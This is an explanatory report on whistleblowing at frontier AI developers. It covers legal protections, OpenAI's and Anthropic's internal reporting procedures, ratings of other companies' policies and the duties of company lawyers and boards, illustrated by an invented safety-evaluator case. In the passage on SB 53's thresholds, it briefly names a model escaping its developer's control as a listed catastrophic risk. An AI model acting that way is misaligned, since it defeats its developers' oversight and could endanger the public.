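# Whistleblowing and escalation to company leadership at AI developers: routes, legal protections and outcomes

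## What whistleblowing and escalation mean at an AI company

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation by someone who knows about it through their work. Escalation is more routine and means taking a concern to someone more senior, either after or instead of raising it with colleagues or a manager. The two overlap at companies that develop artificial intelligence, because an employee who thinks a model is dangerous may write to the chief executive or the company's lawyers before contacting a government agency or a journalist. How the company handles the message and what it may do to the sender depend on company policy, contracts and local law.

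This report mostly covers frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most have their headquarters in California. The large ones publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing and safeguarding their strongest models. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In 2024, current and former employees of these companies drew wide attention by signing an open letter that asked for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out options for protecting whistleblowers, and that September the state enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which includes whistleblower rules written for frontier developers.

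In an invented example, a safety evaluator works for a privately held frontier developer in San Francisco with revenue above $500 million a year. She tests new models for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can give expert help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company's safety framework requires that test before release. Five days before a launch, she can find no sign that anyone has run it, and her manager tells her the date will not move. She then emails the chief executive and the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, asking them to hold the release and citing the missing test and the passage of the framework that requires it. She has told nobody outside the company. She is an employee with no fixed term, holds shares she has not yet fully earned, and lives in the United States on a visa the company sponsors. She may be wrong, because another team could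 have run the test or the leadership could have changed the framework without her knowing.

### Reports, recipients and retaliation

Her email is an internal report, which is a concern raised with someone inside the company, including its lawyers and board. It would have been an external report if she had sent the same text to a regulator, a law enforcement body or a legislature, and a public disclosure if she had given it to a newspaper or posted it online. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum protections for people who report breaches of EU law, makes much the same distinctions.

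The distinction matters because a law may protect workers who use one route but not those who use another. The directive lets workers choose between internal and external reporting, but attaches further conditions to public disclosure. In the United States, legal protection for going to the press is weaker still. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from a non-profit that supports AI insiders, Ganz and Koch (2026) ask legislators for many new protections. They leave out protection for disclosures to the press because, they say, it has no American precedent.

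A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. The reporter does not have to be right, but usually must have reasonably believed what they reported. Ganz and Koch describe reasonable belief as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed in the same circumstances. If another team had run the missing test, the evaluator's report could still be protected, as long as a competent colleague with access to the same records would also have thought the test was missing.

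Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm done to someone because they raised a concern. The European Union counts omissions as well as acts, so withholding a promotion can qualify. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also covers subtle treatment, such as a pattern of isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The exclusion is reasonable because raising a concern cannot make an employee immune from criticism of their work, though many disputes begin over whether it applies. If an evaluator gets a poor review three weeks after emailing a concern, the review might be honest feedback or punishment, and it could read the same either way.

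OpenAI lets staff report suspected misconduct to a manager, the compliance team (which receives, tracks and investigates reports), human resources, the legal department or an anonymous line. It prefers that employees raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions. If that fails, they can go to the compliance team, which may pass the matter to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

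These recipients have different powers and interests. A manager knows the technical background but may have made the decision in question. The general counsel can start an inquiry, but is the company's lawyer, not the evaluator's. A chief executive can stop a launch with one message, but may also have the strongest reasons to let it go ahead. The board supervises the chief executive but relies on executives for much of its information.

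Recipients outside the company include Congress, the National Labor Relations Board, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces securities law, and the California Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline. OpenAI names all of these to its staff and says they need not tell the company first. Agencies have legal powers that colleagues lack, but it is less certain that they can judge a claim about a missing capability test. Ganz and Koch want agencies that take AI reports to have access to technical experts.

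### At-will employment

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) describes at-will employment as the presumption in every U.S. state except Montana. Under it, an employer may dismiss a worker, cut pay or change the terms of the job for any reason that isn't illegal, or for no reason. Montana requires good cause for dismissal once a probationary period is over, and most other countries allow dismissal only for cause. In California, *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024) lets either side end a job of no specified term "on notice to the other".

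The evaluator's employer can therefore dismiss her over the email without showing that it was mistaken or disruptive, unless she can point to a rule that forbids dismissing her for that reason.

A company's own promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable. Many state courts will treat a handbook or policy as an implied contract, but the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) notes that employers can avoid this by clearly stating that their policies create no contractual rights. Courts have also made an exception to at-will employment for dismissals that violate public policy, such as firing someone for refusing to commit perjury. States disagree on how broad this exception is, and most recognize only policies already expressed in their constitutions or statutes.

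*Sullivan v Harnisch*, a 2012 decision of the New York Court of Appeals, shows how little protection an employee can have without a statute. Joseph Sullivan was chief compliance officer of a hedge fund and, by his account, owned 15 per cent of it. He alleged that he confronted the chief executive, William Harnisch, for selling shares from personal and family accounts ahead of the fund's clients, and that the firm dismissed him days later. The two men were also in dispute over Sullivan's ownership stake. Without deciding whether the allegations were true, the court held by five votes to two that New York's common law gave an at-will employee no claim for wrongful discharge even if they were. Congress had by then protected people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Sullivan had told nobody outside the firm, and in the majority's view he did not claim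 to have blown a whistle. Chief Judge Jonathan Lippman objected in dissent that compliance officers who wanted to keep their jobs would now stay silent about misconduct.

Sullivan did roughly what the evaluator does: he took a concern within his own job to the person at the top. New York's judges declined to create a protection like the one California's legislature has put in statute, so her prospects are better. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to the government or internally. New York also has a whistleblower statute, which covers dangers to public health and safety. Congress has passed whistleblower statutes for railway workers, food companies and others, but no general one for private employees, so the protection an American has when reporting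 a danger at work depends a good deal on the state and the industry.

Even under a good statute, the two sides may dispute why an employee was dismissed, since the employer will usually give a reason other than the whistleblowing. When OpenAI dismissed three employees in 2026, the employees said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

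### What is unusual about AI

Whistleblower law developed in industries with settled rules, where an insider could usually point to the rule that someone had broken. Many of the harms people fear from AI break no law. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that the model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help in making biological weapons. Section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who reported this unless the release violated some law. SB 53, which passed after LawAI wrote, now covers part of this gap, but only for very large catastrophes. Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, offers a smaller-scale example, in which models form emotional attachments with users and contribute to psychotic episodes. That is a danger to public health on any ordinary reading, but it probably falls short of the act's threshold.

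Outsiders also see very little of what happens inside an AI company. Only a few staff, or someone with access to its internal systems, would know the results of an unpublished capability test or that nobody ran one. Ganz and Koch therefore argue that employees are much better placed than regulators to detect risks. They cite figures from other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40 per cent of frauds and internal audits 16.5 per cent. Fraud leaves victims and false accounts, so these figures are a loose guide to how well insiders would catch a dangerous model, but the argument that employees can see more than regulators does not depend on them.

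Pay also puts pressure on the evaluator. Ganz and Koch report, using figures supplied by employees, that the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year. Shares or similar equity make up 44 to 57 per cent of that, or about $245,000 to $317,000. Such equity typically vests, meaning that employees earn the right to keep it, over several years, and they lose the unvested part if they leave. Dismissal would therefore cost the evaluator much more than her salary. More subtly, her request to hold a launch could lower the value of the equity she and her colleagues own.

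Many workers in the American technology industry are not citizens, and those on an employer-sponsored visa can lose the right to stay in the country when they lose their job. Ganz and Koch note that this also makes it harder to bring a retaliation claim and see it through. A court might take two years to find that the company acted unlawfully, and the evaluator might have spent most of that time living abroad.

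In most firms, a person who reports a danger has stepped outside their normal duties. Safety researchers and evaluators at AI companies, however, are paid to raise dangers and do so every week. An employer can therefore argue that a warning was merely "duty speech" and had no legal protection. It is also harder to tell when routine reporting has become escalation, since the tenth message about a missing test may read much like the first nine.

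### Three kinds of concern

Employees tend to describe any whistleblowing or escalation as "raising a safety concern". Law and company procedure separate it into categories, and the same concern can be treated quite differently depending on its category.

Reports of a **breach of law** are the easiest to protect. A frontier developer violates SB 53 if it makes a materially false public statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. An employee who reports the false statement is reporting illegal conduct, which whistleblower statutes have always been meant to cover.

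A **breach of the company's safety framework** used to be little more than a broken promise, because developers wrote these documents voluntarily. In California, SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This requirement covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, though only the Attorney General may sue for it. The evaluator's company is above both thresholds, so if it skips a test that its framework requires, it has probably broken the law. At a frontier developer with lower revenue, the same omission would not violate the act, though a false statement about managing catastrophic risk still could.

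The company's leadership might answer that it had already dropped the requirement and was about to announce the change. The act lets a developer revise its framework and gives it 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. The evaluator could therefore be wrong about the breach and still have had reasonable cause to believe it had occurred.

Company procedure makes concerns harder to classify. In its policy, OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of an "AI Safety Concern", but places violations of law and intentional violations of its AI safety policies under "Misconduct". Reports of misconduct can lead to an investigation, while safety concerns go to a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. A skipped test could fall into either category, and an employee who sees only that the test is missing often cannot know whether anyone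 skipped it on purpose.

The remaining case is a **lawful decision that an employee thinks is dangerous**. Suppose the evaluator's company had run the test, the model had come in just under the framework's limit, and the chief executive had approved the release over her objection. This would break no rule. OpenAI asks staff in this position to consider whether the decision rested on good intent, sound reasoning and real debate, and if so to accept that disagreement alone does not mean something went wrong. This is reasonable, because a company could hardly release anything if every disagreement became a complaint. However, the people who judge whether the debate was adequate are mostly those who took part in it.

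The law offers such an employee much less. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who warn of a danger that breaks no law, but the danger must be specific and substantial and must arise from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of one of a few listed types, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The evaluator's objection to a narrow pass might meet that standard if she could explain how the model would contribute to such an event, but an email saying only that the margin was too thin probably would not.

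## How a report is handled inside OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

A developer's internal procedure determines who reads a warning like the evaluator's, what they ask about it and when she hears back. Most developers keep theirs private. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, had outside experts grade nine developers. The index found published whistleblowing policies at only two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's policy covers misconduct and safety concerns of every kind, while Anthropic's covers only breaches of its safety framework.

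### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns separately. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security's lawyers. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to work out whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with human resources and others who need to know, and takes them to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. The reporter should get an update within 30 days of the report, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and hear when the case closes. OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough.

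When someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team consults subject-matter experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. The team may conclude that the concern involves a business or policy decision that the right people are handling, or it may escalate the concern as far as the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but it sets no deadline. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the misconduct procedure.

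A safety review and a misconduct investigation could reach different conclusions about the same skipped test. If the head of safety decided, after a full discussion, that the test wasn't worth running, the review might find nothing wrong, because a suitable person made an informed decision. A misconduct investigator would still have to ask whether the framework required the test.

OpenAI's previous policy, from October 2024, was three pages long and had no deadlines. It told employees who gave their names that they might get feedback, case by case. Complaints about launches and other business decisions went to the teams in charge of them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that the channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. In the January 2026 revision, OpenAI gave the compliance team the central role instead, though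 employees can still report misconduct to Legal.

Not every change helped employees. In 2024 OpenAI listed violations of its AI safety policies, intentional or not, as an example of a reportable concern. Misconduct now covers only intentional or unlawful violations, so an employee who notices that a colleague forgot to run a test has a weaker claim to a formal investigation. OpenAI also dropped a sentence that forbade staff to seek out the identity of anonymous reporters. It now says that it cannot access the metadata that would identify them, but a manager could still guess from the content of a report. On the other hand, OpenAI no longer asks employees not to conduct their own review, a request that would have been awkward for an evaluator whose concern depends on searching the records for a test result.

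### The evaluator's email under OpenAI's policy

If the evaluator's employer used OpenAI's policy, her email would not have gone to the compliance team. But OpenAI also accepts misconduct reports through its legal department and expects managers to escalate concerns promptly, so one of her two recipients should forward it. It is unclear whether the two business days start when she sends the email or when Compliance receives it, which could matter with five days to the launch.

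Compliance then has to decide which procedure applies, because both cover a breach of the framework that may also violate SB 53. Her email cites the framework but not the statute. Adding a sentence about the statute would make it harder to treat her report as a disagreement about whether the model is ready.

Even under the misconduct procedure, the evaluator could get an acknowledgement before the launch and then hear nothing until 25 days after it. OpenAI's policy has no rule for delaying a launch while someone looks into a concern, so the launch goes ahead on schedule unless someone with authority over the release postpones it, though few companies would let any employee stop a product by filing a report. An ordinary launch discussion, the route OpenAI prefers, might also turn up a missing test result in an afternoon, but the evaluator has already tried her manager.

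Finding independent experts to judge a technical report can also be difficult. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing function can consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards. At AI developers, however, the people who know most about biological-weapons tests are often those responsible for running them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), drawing on a *Financial Times* report, said that OpenAI had divided the work of its preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks all report to its head of safety. On either account, a review of a missing biological test would probably draw on experts who answer to the same executive as the people who should have run it.

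The reviewers might also disagree with her about what the framework requires. In early 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and said the model's safety report had clarified ambiguous language in the Preparedness Framework. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. An employee who had raised the same concern internally could have received the same answer from the people who wrote the framework.

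In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said that it includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If only the Preparedness Framework mentioned the missing test, OpenAI could argue that skipping it broke an internal rule but no law. The evaluator's report would then be treated as a safety concern again, with no deadline.

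Referring a concern upward might not resolve it either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the Safety Advisory Group as an internal group of company leaders who oversee the framework and recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can override the group, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove that power. The board's committee is further from the launch, but OpenAI does not list it among the places where employees can take concerns. OpenAI did tell the Institute that whistleblowers can report to a board member or committee, but an employee who reads only the policy would not know that.

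### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, though the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that the company planned to share more. In December it published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It handles other violations of law or company rules under a broader internal policy that it has not published.

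The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in 2024, advises insiders at AI companies and presses those companies to improve their reporting systems. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) sets out the main steps at Anthropic. Under the December text, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), then Jared Kaplan, who is in charge of carrying out the framework. Reports about the RSO's own behaviour went to Anthropic's president. Staff could report anonymously through a tool supplied by an outside company, NAVEX. AIWI was confused about how this policy related to the unpublished ones and said it would ask.

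Anthropic released a revised version to its staff in February 2026. It told the Future of Life Institute that the revision expands the reporting channels, matches the third version of the RSP and lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. The Institute scored a text dated 24 March. An informal inquiry would suit the evaluator, who can't find a result but doesn't know whether anyone broke a rule. A quick answer could make a formal complaint unnecessary. But if the answer is vague, she may have used two of her five days without making a report that anyone has to investigate.

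Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, sets out the company's main promises on formal reports. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names, and can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic says it will investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms and document its findings. It also commits to updating the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it will notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, though an executive with a board seat would satisfy the wording.

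Anthropic has therefore made its firmest commitment to its board, and OpenAI has made its firmest to the person reporting. Anthropic's board should hear about every report of noncompliance within about three months, but the only timing the reporter is given is "promptly". OpenAI's policy gives someone who reports misconduct a date by which to expect an update, but it does not require anyone to give the board regular figures.

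### The evaluator's email under Anthropic's policy

Under Anthropic's rules, her email might again have gone to the wrong people, unless the chief executive or general counsel was the alternative recipient. Suppose one of them forwards it to the RSO, who not only receives reports of noncompliance but also approves deployment decisions and interprets the framework. If the RSO approved this launch, she is asking the RSO to find that the approval was a mistake. She can and should choose the other recipient, but that executive would still be applying a framework that the RSO interprets.

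She would also have trouble finding a sentence in the framework that the company had broken. Since October 2024, Anthropic has preferred to make a general case that a model is safe enough rather than follow a fixed list of tests. It explained then that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In the current version, it says it cannot yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. This approach is sensible while the science is young, and keeping a bad old test just to have a clear rule would hardly be worthwhile. But it means she would be reporting a disagreement about judgment, which is much harder to substantiate than a missing item on a list. She could argue that the case for release is weak without the biological test, and the RSO could reply that other evidence was enough.

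Anthropic says in its RSP that it addresses SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance frameworks. Breaching one of those frameworks might not breach the RSP, in which case an employee's report could fall under the internal policy that outsiders cannot read.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its framework. The reviewers might later discover that nobody investigated the evaluator's report, but they don't assess whether the company's decisions were sound, so they would not catch an investigation that reached a poor conclusion.

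### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment of OpenAI

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts, including a professor of business ethics, a San Francisco employment lawyer and a former Apple employee who had faced retaliation. They compared the policy with the European Union's whistleblowing directive and principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. AIWI sent the results to OpenAI's leadership. When the new policy came out, AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that OpenAI had wholly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published.

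OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy when it received AIWI's findings, so it is unclear how much the review influenced the revisions. AIWI called its assessment preliminary and based it only on the published text.

AIWI was probably too generous about deadlines. It praised the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update without noting that OpenAI offers them only for reports of misconduct. It also welcomed the follow-up contact 30 to 45 days after a case closes, but OpenAI says only that it "may" follow up, and only on certain kinds of report, such as those about retaliation or harassment. An evaluator who reported a missing test and lost her project two months later would have to report the retaliation herself.

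The gaps AIWI found are more serious than the missing deadlines. One concerns the compliance team, which has a bigger role than before. OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy how independent the team is of Legal, human resources and the executives it might have to investigate. OpenAI partly answered this a few months later in its survey response to the Future of Life Institute, saying that the whistleblowing function can open investigations on its own, including into senior management, and can hire outside experts without approval. This is a good rule if it works that way, and OpenAI could easily add it to the policy. The investigators would still be OpenAI employees, and their findings would go to a manager before anyone decided the outcome.

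OpenAI also gives the evaluator no set way to appeal if Compliance tells her that the proper people made the decision, and no stated right to take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee. She can still report to an outside authority.

AIWI points out that OpenAI does not say whether its promise against retaliation gives employees any rights beyond those in statute. OpenAI also does not say whether it would claim lawyer-client confidentiality over discussions of a report if the reporter later sued. That claim could let the company withhold messages that show why it dismissed someone. AIWI also notes that only OpenAI's appendix for the European Union requires a reporter's consent before the company shares their identity. OpenAI promises the evaluator, who is in San Francisco, that it will share her name on a "strict need-to-know basis".

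The remaining gap is published statistics. OpenAI's policy does not indicate that the company measures how well the system works or reports the results to its board, staff or the public. AIWI also listed several requirements of California's law that the policy omits, such as monthly updates for the reporter. It acknowledged that OpenAI might do all of this without saying so, but employees deciding whether to report cannot rely on practices they don't know about.

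### The campaign for publication

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, Publish Your Policies, to get every developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. More than 35 signatories have joined, including former employees of AI companies, legal experts and academics. *AI Companies*, the campaign's open call, grades openness in levels. At level 0, a company says little more than that it has a policy. At level 1, the minimum AIWI asks for, it publishes the whole policy. At level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously and how many reporters later left.

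The argument for publishing these policies is that employees cannot trust a channel they have never examined, and that a procedure for handling complaints contains no trade secrets. AIWI says its interviews showed that many insiders did not know about or understand their company's system. One insider told AIWI they expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using the official channels. AIWI gives no figures, and people who answer questions from a whistleblowing organisation may be warier than their colleagues. Still, publishing a policy takes little effort, and it has already let outsiders find faults that a company could fix. AIWI accepts that a published policy can be bad and that employees may be too afraid to use a good one.

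AIWI says that OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy after public criticism of its non-disparagement agreements, and that Anthropic was the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The claim about Anthropic is generous, because California had enacted SB 53 three months before Anthropic published, and AIWI's own campaign was five months old. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53.

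### What other developers publish

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy as of 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence. Google's code of conduct, which covers contractors as well as employees, lists channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. The company gave further details only in its answers to the Institute.

Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that it shares with its personnel and summarises in its code of conduct. It told the Institute that it was also writing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks. Under that procedure, employees will be able to report anonymously, and every report will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A Meta employee in the evaluator's position would therefore report a hurried launch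 to the executive in charge of AI, among others.

xAI publishes no policy, though it has said that its employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. Mistral, the French developer, says it has a formal policy but has not released it. The Institute found no public policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, and only some general rules in the code of ethics of Alibaba, a third.

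The Institute also scores the quality of each company's policy from 0 to 10. Its staff rate 29 items, such as whether reporters can appeal, and average the ratings in five groups. The table compares these scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The last column gives the grade for governance and accountability, which also reflects company structure and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

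| Developer | Policy score, November 2025 | Policy score, July 2026 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | C- |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | C |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | F |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | D- |
| Mistral | not scored | 0.5 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | F |

The gap between the top four and the rest is large enough to take seriously, but the order within the top three is not reliable. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI states in its policy that its anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, lets the company communicate with reporters without learning who they are. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to 5.6, level with Google. Google's score rose by 0.7 even though it reported no changes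 since the previous year. Its marks also rely on survey answers that outsiders cannot check against a published policy. According to AIWI, Google came in the bottom three when researchers in the Netherlands evaluated the whistleblowing systems of more than 70 companies.

The Institute and AIWI are also not fully independent of each other, since AIWI supported the Institute's research on these policies. They still sometimes disagree. The Institute gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, while AIWI criticized OpenAI for lacking one. The Institute's mark fits OpenAI's survey answer about reporting to the board, and AIWI's criticism fits the text that employees read.

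A company can have a good policy score and still treat its critics badly. The Institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They criticized Meta most harshly, which has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. Anthropic has come closest to publishing results, by promising to monitor its system and giving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, some informal information about the system's use. Outside these nine companies, such figures are fairly common. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The Institute names Microsoft, which it does not grade, among the large companies that are open about their systems and publish annual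 figures.

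## What chief executives, company lawyers and boards must do with a warning

Once the evaluator's emailed warning arrives, the chief executive and the general counsel have legal duties to the company that could oblige them to look into it. If they ignore it, a shareholder or regulator might have a case against them, but the evaluator would not, unless they also retaliated against her.

### The general counsel's client

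When an employee takes a concern to the company's lawyer, the conversation is confidential for the company's benefit, though she may assume it is protected in the way a talk with her own lawyer would be. The leading case is *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1981. A subsidiary of the drug maker Upjohn had paid foreign officials to win business. The general counsel sent questionnaires to managers abroad and interviewed staff, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The court held that Upjohn's attorney-client privilege, which keeps requests for legal advice out of an opponent's hands, covered what employees had told the lawyers, even employees well below the top.

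Company lawyers now open internal interviews with an "Upjohn warning". The lawyer tells the employee that the company is the only client and that it alone controls the attorney-client privilege. The company may therefore pass on whatever she says, including to the government, without asking her. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that control of the privilege passes to new management when the old managers leave, so a new board might not honor a promise of secrecy made by the current general counsel.

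The State Bar of California's *Rules of Professional Conduct* require a company lawyer to explain who the client is whenever the lawyer knows, or should know, that the company's interests are opposed to those of the person the lawyer is dealing with. At first the general counsel might see no conflict with an employee who only wants someone to run a test. The conflict becomes plain if the company starts to ask whether she broke a confidentiality rule while searching for the result. By then she may have told the general counsel a good deal, which the general counsel can repeat to the chief executive and to the lawyers who would defend the company if she sued. A lawyer who represents only her could keep her secrets, and she should probably talk to one before any interview.

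The privilege covers communications, not the facts in them. She could tell the California Attorney General that she found no test result, even if she had already told the general counsel. Forwarding the general counsel's reply would be much riskier if it contained legal advice.

*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's advice to companies, recommends that they consider bringing in outside lawyers, which may strengthen a claim of privilege over the investigation and add some independence. The independence would help the evaluator, but privilege might keep the findings from her. The firm also tells companies to give investigators access to AI expertise and to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, since one sound point in a poor complaint can cause trouble later.

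### When a company lawyer must go higher

A company lawyer sometimes has to take a matter above the executives who give the instructions. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023) describes when, but it is a model rule, and lawyers must follow the version their state adopts. California's version covers all private organisations, so the evaluator's general counsel must follow it even though the company has no public shareholders.

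The duty begins when the lawyer knows that someone in the company is acting, or refusing to act, in a way the lawyer should recognise as a breach of law likely to cause the company substantial injury. The lawyer must then ordinarily refer the matter to a higher authority in the company and, if it is serious enough, to the highest one. The D.C. Bar explains in its comments on the same rule that the highest authority is usually the board, though the law may sometimes give that role to the independent directors.

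These conditions leave the general counsel a lot of discretion. After reading that the evaluator cannot find the test, the general counsel still does not know that nobody ran it. If the head of safety admits that the team skipped it, the general counsel has to decide whether this breaks SB 53 and whether the harm to the company would be substantial. The fine would be small for a company of this size, but the harm from a public scandal might not be. The general counsel may also first ask the head of safety to reconsider. If the team then runs the test, the board might never hear that it was skipped, which seems reasonable for an honest mistake caught in time.

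Under California's official comments, lawyers must ordinarily accept a company's lawful policy choices, "including ones entailing serious risk", but they may take a matter to the board if it is important enough. So if the model had narrowly passed its test and the evaluator still objected, her general counsel could tell the directors but would not have to.

If the board has been fully warned and releases the model anyway, the American Bar Association's rule would let the lawyer disclose confidential information outside the company, provided the violation is clear and substantial injury to the company, rather than to the public, is reasonably certain. California's rule has no such exception, so the lawyer must protect the client's confidences and may have to resign. Lawyers in California can separately disclose a confidence to prevent a crime likely to kill or seriously injure someone, but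 SB 53 carries civil rather than criminal penalties, so a skipped test would not qualify by itself.

Congress created a more detailed procedure for listed companies after the energy company Enron collapsed. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to set standards for lawyers who practise before it, including those who advise on documents that a company will file with it. The resulting rules are Part 205 of the SEC's regulations (SEC, 2012).

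Under Part 205, a lawyer who becomes aware of evidence of a material violation must report it at once to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must make whatever inquiry seems appropriate and tell the reporting lawyer the outcome. Unless the chief legal officer reasonably concludes from the inquiry that there is no violation, they must also take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond properly. If the reporting lawyer does not reasonably believe that the company has responded appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the board's audit committee or, if there is none, to another committee of independent directors or the full board. A lawyer who reasonably believes that reporting to the executives would be futile can go straight to the directors.

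The violation doesn't have to involve securities. It can be a breach of fiduciary duty or a "similar material violation" of any federal or state law, which might include SB 53. The evidence must be credible and strong enough that a prudent lawyer would be unreasonable not to conclude that a violation was reasonably likely. The company can give an "appropriate response" without correcting anything, by having a lawyer review the evidence and advise that it has a colourable (at least arguable) defence. This requires the consent of the board or one of its committees, so at least some directors would know about the problem.

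None of this gives the evaluator a right to an answer. The chief legal officer must reply to the lawyer who reported, not to the employee who told that lawyer. Private individuals cannot sue to enforce Part 205.

Part 205 covers companies with registered shares and companies that have filed a registration statement that is not yet in effect. Google's parent and Meta have been listed for years. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its registration statement, and its shares began trading in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June.

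It is less clear whether Part 205 covers OpenAI's lawyers. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the company had submitted preliminary papers in June, and *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that its chief executive had ruled out a listing in 2026. *SEC Posts FAQs re Confidential Submission of Registration Statements*, by the law firm Cooley, said that a confidential draft is technically not a "filing". Cooley was writing for other purposes, about a scheme for smaller companies, but if the same reading applies here, OpenAI's lawyers are not yet subject to Part 205. The evaluator's employer has filed nothing, so her general counsel has only the California rule to follow.

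### The duty of oversight

Directors have their own duty under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated. Whether the company is private or listed, they must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches them. William Allen, a Delaware judge, set out this duty in a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark. The state's Supreme Court later said directors fail in it if they set up no reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore what comes through it. Lawyers call a warning sign that directors ignore in this way a "red flag".

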